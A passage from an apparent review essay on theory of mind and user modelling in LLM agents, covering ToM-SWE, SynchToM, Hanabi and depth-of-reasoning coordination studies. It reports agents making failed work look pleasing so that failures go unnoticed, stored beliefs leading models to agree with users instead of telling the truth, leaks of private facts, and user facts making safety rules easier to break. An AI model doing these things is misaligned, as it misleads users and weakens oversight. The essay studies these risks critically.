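The coding agent's score fell by 34 points with the demanding users, while the pair's fell by less than 4. Knowing how to question a particular user is a real skill, but the size of the benefit depends on how strictly the simulated users refuse to answer. A real developer may dislike a late question and still answer it if the work depends on the answer.

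The 11.5-point gain on Ambiguous SWE-bench can't come from stored history, so some of the benefit may come from having another model analyze the problem. The user-modelling agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 in all the main comparisons, so when the coding agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3-480B, the gain may include the effect of using a stronger model.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. Also using τ-bench, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing the model that played the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. A 9-point shift would not erase a 42-point gain, but τ-bench's users follow less strict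 rules than those in Stateful SWE-bench.

Satisfaction scores from simulated users need even more caution. When the pair failed a task, the simulated developer still gave a high score 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the coding agent alone and 14.0% for the history-searching agent. A system that knows a user's preferences can apparently make failed work more pleasing, which could make the failure harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues checked 30 of the satisfaction scores by hand, and these correlated well with human ratings (0.86). But *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that four suites for evaluating simulators all failed to detect simulated users that favoured one agent in their feedback.

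Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with 17 professional developers, who used it for three weeks on their own work. Across 209 sessions it made 174 suggestions, of which the developers accepted 74.1% unchanged and another 12.1% after editing. This is good evidence that they found the suggestions acceptable, but nobody in the study worked without them, so it doesn't show that the developers got more done or worked faster. Some suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function, would suit almost any developer, so they need no model of the individual.

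The suggestions worked best when a request left out some details but gave enough technical context, and failed more often when it was extremely vague. In a sample of 50, successful suggestions typically had confidence scores of 90–95%, while failed ones often had lower scores, such as 70%. An assistant could therefore ask the user a question when its confidence is low.

### When the user is wrong about the problem

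A profile of preferences doesn't help much when the user misunderstands the situation. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynchToM, a benchmark for this case. In each of its 390 items, a user with a mistaken belief asks for something that makes sense only if the belief is true. In one, a home cook wants to make stock for a Chinese hot pot by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water, thinking that the paste, which is a dipping sauce, works like a stock cube.

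The model receives the user's instruction, an initial observation and up to ten turns of the user's actions and their results. It must then explain the user's belief, describe the user's background and propose a solution. In the hot-pot case, InternLM-3 8B suggested egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 identified that the cook had mistaken a sauce for a soup base and recommended making a proper broth.

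The items cover software, personal preferences, education and culture. Qwen3-32B marks each answer against a yes-or-no checklist, and the score is the percentage of points met. The table gives plain averages of the published scores in the four domains.

| Model | Belief, no turns | Belief, 10 turns | Solution, no turns | Solution, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 72.9 |
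| Grok 4 | 55.1 | 68.0 | 45.0 | 71.9 |
| Kimi-K2 Thinking | 54.7 | 64.7 | 47.0 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.5 | 65.9 | 48.2 | 68.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 47.3 | 56.8 | 37.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 | 52.6 | 35.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.1 | 55.4 | 32.0 | 59.5 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 36.9 | 51.0 | 27.4 | 57.0 |
| InternLM-3 8B | 29.7 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 32.2 | 44.3 | 19.8 | 45.2 |
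| Llama 4 Scout | 26.1 | 33.5 | 11.9 | 30.7 |

Seeing the user's actions improved the models' solutions much more than their explanations of what the user believed. With ten turns, MiniMax-M2.1 proposed solutions almost as good as Gemini 3 Pro's, though it was 9 points worse at explaining the user's beliefs. This is probably because the turns also include the results of each action, which depend on the real cause of the problem, so a model can use them to diagnose the fault without working out what the user thinks.

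SynchToM is also a weaker test than it seems of whether a model notices a mistaken belief. The prompt tells the model to explain the user's belief, and every user is mistaken, just as every character in SimpleToM is unaware. A model that always assumed an error would therefore lose no points for doing so.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether a correct user model helps by adding one to the prompt. For comparison, they added the belief and profile of a randomly chosen other user. These are average solution scores across the four domains:

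| Model | Turns shown | Nothing added | Correct belief and profile | Another user's belief and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 38.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0 | 37.9 | 48.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 67.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 10 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 52.4 | 54.8 | 47.0 |

With no previous conversation turns, a correct user model raised scores by 5 to 10 points, and a wrong one lowered them by 7 to 10. After ten turns, a correct model added at most 4 points. An explicit user model is therefore most useful at the start of a conversation, when errors in it are also most harmful.

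Reinforcement learning produced gains of a similar size. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on other items of this kind. The solution accounted for 40% of the reward, the belief and the profile for 25% each, and the format for 10%. With ten turns, the model's solution score rose by 2.4 points for software and preferences, 2.7 for education and 6.2 for culture, which was not in the training data. Its average profile score fell by 2.6 points. Without any turns, its solution score for culture fell from 23.8 to 13.6. Because training directly rewarded good solutions, better belief tracking may not have caused the gains.

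They also gave Qwen3-8B the best belief and profile from three models, which raised its solution score by 12 points in the culture domain but changed its scores in the other domains by less than 2 points. A judge chose the best belief and profile using the official checklist, which an assistant in real use would not have.

### Working with a partner

Even a user who understands the situation may leave out part of a request. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested how agents handle such requests in a grid of doors, keys and gems. In one of 20 scenarios, a simulated person walks to a red door and asks the agent for the red key. Reaching the gem behind that door also requires opening a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys. With seven worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the 52 people who played the agent's role,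 though the people saw only two walkthroughs.

Saad and colleagues cite a study of people and an agent working in real time in a shared workspace, in which theory of mind improved understanding of a partner but not the team's performance.

Results are also inconsistent when all the partners are language models. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to a simulated city, where districts lose health when supplies run low. They switched two modules on and off: one in which each agent wrote down what it predicted the others would do, and one in which it wrote down its own view of the situation and a logic program checked this for contradictions.

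GPT-4o did well in every configuration, which left the modules little to improve. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote only its expectations of the others, and got worse when it also wrote its own view. Kostka and Chudziak report that weaker models often mispredicted their partners and coordinated badly as a result, although GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both modules. They ran no significance tests, so some of these differences may be noise. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

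The agents in this simulation also posted their plans in a shared memory. Predicting a partner's action adds little when the partner has just announced it, and can do harm if the agent trusts the prediction over the announcement. The logic check can't prevent this, because a false prediction may be consistent with everything else the agent believes.

In the card game Hanabi, players can't announce their plans. They see everyone's cards except their own and have to interpret short hints. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models play in teams of five. The player who gave a hint wrote down its purpose and predicted how the recipient would interpret it, and the recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. A language model then compared these statements.

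Teams scored higher when recipients interpreted hints correctly (a correlation of 0.76 across models) and when hint-givers predicted that interpretation correctly (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise interpreting hints, the simpler skill, but with only 14 models the difference between the correlations could be due to chance. Interpreting hints well was also not enough to play well. Llama 3.3 70B interpreted them about as accurately as Qwen3-8B (81.7 and 82.3 out of 100), but its average game score was 7.2, compared with 22.9 for Qwen3-8B.

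### Why deeper modelling can harm coordination

A question about nested beliefs has a fixed answer, so reasoning through every layer is always right. In coordination, the right depth depends on the partner. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, show this with agents that reason to a set depth. A depth-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings. An agent of depth *k* assumes that its partner has depth *k* − 1, predicts the partner's action, and picks the best response:

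own action = the action *a* that maximises Q(state, predicted partner action, *a*)

Q is the total reward the agent expects from that pair of actions. In the simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose A or B without communicating, and score only if their choices differ. Suppose both have just chosen A:

| Depth | What the agent expects its partner to do | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no prediction | Switches to B |
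| 1 | Switch to B | Stays with A |
| 2 | Stay with A | Switches to B |

Two depth-1 agents both stay with A, each waiting for the other to move, and fail in every round. Two depth-2 agents both switch and also fail. A depth-0 and a depth-1 agent succeed immediately. Agents therefore succeed together when their depths are one level apart, because the deeper agent then predicts its partner correctly.

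Mu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B in the choice game, a grid where two agents must pass each other, and the cooking game Overcooked. Where the depths differ, the table shows the average of the two orders of play.

| Depths | Choice game: points (maximum 75) | Grid: steps (limit 30) | Overcooked: steps (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
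| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 29.1 | 97.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.0 | 50.0 |

Raising an agent from depth 1 to depth 2 breaks its coordination with a depth-0 partner, even if it reasons perfectly at the new depth. The agent now expects its partner to anticipate the agent's move, which a depth-0 partner doesn't do. With real models, each added layer also adds a prediction that can be wrong.

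Mu and colleagues' solution is an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It simulates partners of depth 0, 1 and 2, records how often each one correctly predicts the real partner's action, and uses these records to choose which prediction to respond to. With partners of fixed depth, it scored 70 to 75 points in the choice game. But when two copies played together and each always used the most accurate predictor so far, they scored zero because they kept changing their estimates at the same time. A version that chose among the predictors at random, favouring the more accurate ones, averaged 68 points when paired with its own copy.

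These games exaggerate the problem because the agents can't talk, start out in conflict, and have symmetrical positions. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the model's answers more random, mismatched pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, and one matched pair averaged only 46.5. An assistant and its user can usually settle such a conflict with one message. A convention, such as letting the user go first, would also settle it without any model of the partner.

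Stronger models alone may not solve the problem. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably improve coordination.

### What a stored user model costs

The user-modelling agent in *ToM-SWE* is cheap compared with the coding agent it supports. With Claude Sonnet 4, it added $0.17 per session to the coding agent's $1.08, or about 16%. With GPT-5 nano, it cost $0.02. A user model that an agent consults only occasionally is easier to afford than methods that compute nested beliefs, which can need over 30 model calls for one short story. The $0.17 covers consultations while the agent is solving a problem, so updating the memory afterwards may cost extra.

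Consultations also take time, because the coding agent waits while the user-modelling agent searches its memory. In Kostka and Chudziak's system, an agent whose beliefs contradict each other gets up to three attempts to revise them before it acts. Such delays hardly matter in a coding session that lasts many minutes, but they would be noticeable in a conversation.

A stored profile can also be wrong or out of date. *ToM-SWE* updates its profile after every session, but the simulated developers in its benchmark never change their preferences, so the results don't show how well the system would discard an outdated preference. SynchToM's test with another user's profile gives a rough idea of the damage a wrong entry can do, especially when the conversation provides little other information.

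Even correct entries can distort an answer. *PersistBench* (2026) is a benchmark for the harm that long-term memories can do. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), 200 of the benchmark's samples test whether memories from an unrelated part of the user's life affect the answer, 200 test whether a stored belief leads the model to agree with the user instead of telling the truth, and 100 test whether the model uses a memory that does help. An assistant that records Ben's belief that the key is in the drawer could therefore use the entry to correct him or to agree with him.

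Stored profiles also create privacy risks. *ToM-SWE* keeps complete session histories and infers users' emotional states, such as frustration, from their messages. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such models could be used for manipulation or surveillance, and recommend asking users for consent and telling them what the system models about them.

An assistant can also reveal private details without bad intent. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses a test called CIMemories, in which a model has a profile of more than 100 facts about an invented user and must complete a task, such as writing to a landlord, for which only some of those facts are appropriate to share. The paper warns that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may volunteer sensitive facts, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Profiles can also weaken other safeguards. *BenchPreS* (2026) cites research in which even harmless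 facts about a user made it easier to get a model to break its safety rules.

Zhou and colleagues suggest running the user-modelling agent on the user's device, so that the full history stays there while the coding agent runs in the cloud. Less information would leave the device, but some still would, because the coding agent receives suggestions containing whatever the user-modelling agent selects as relevant.
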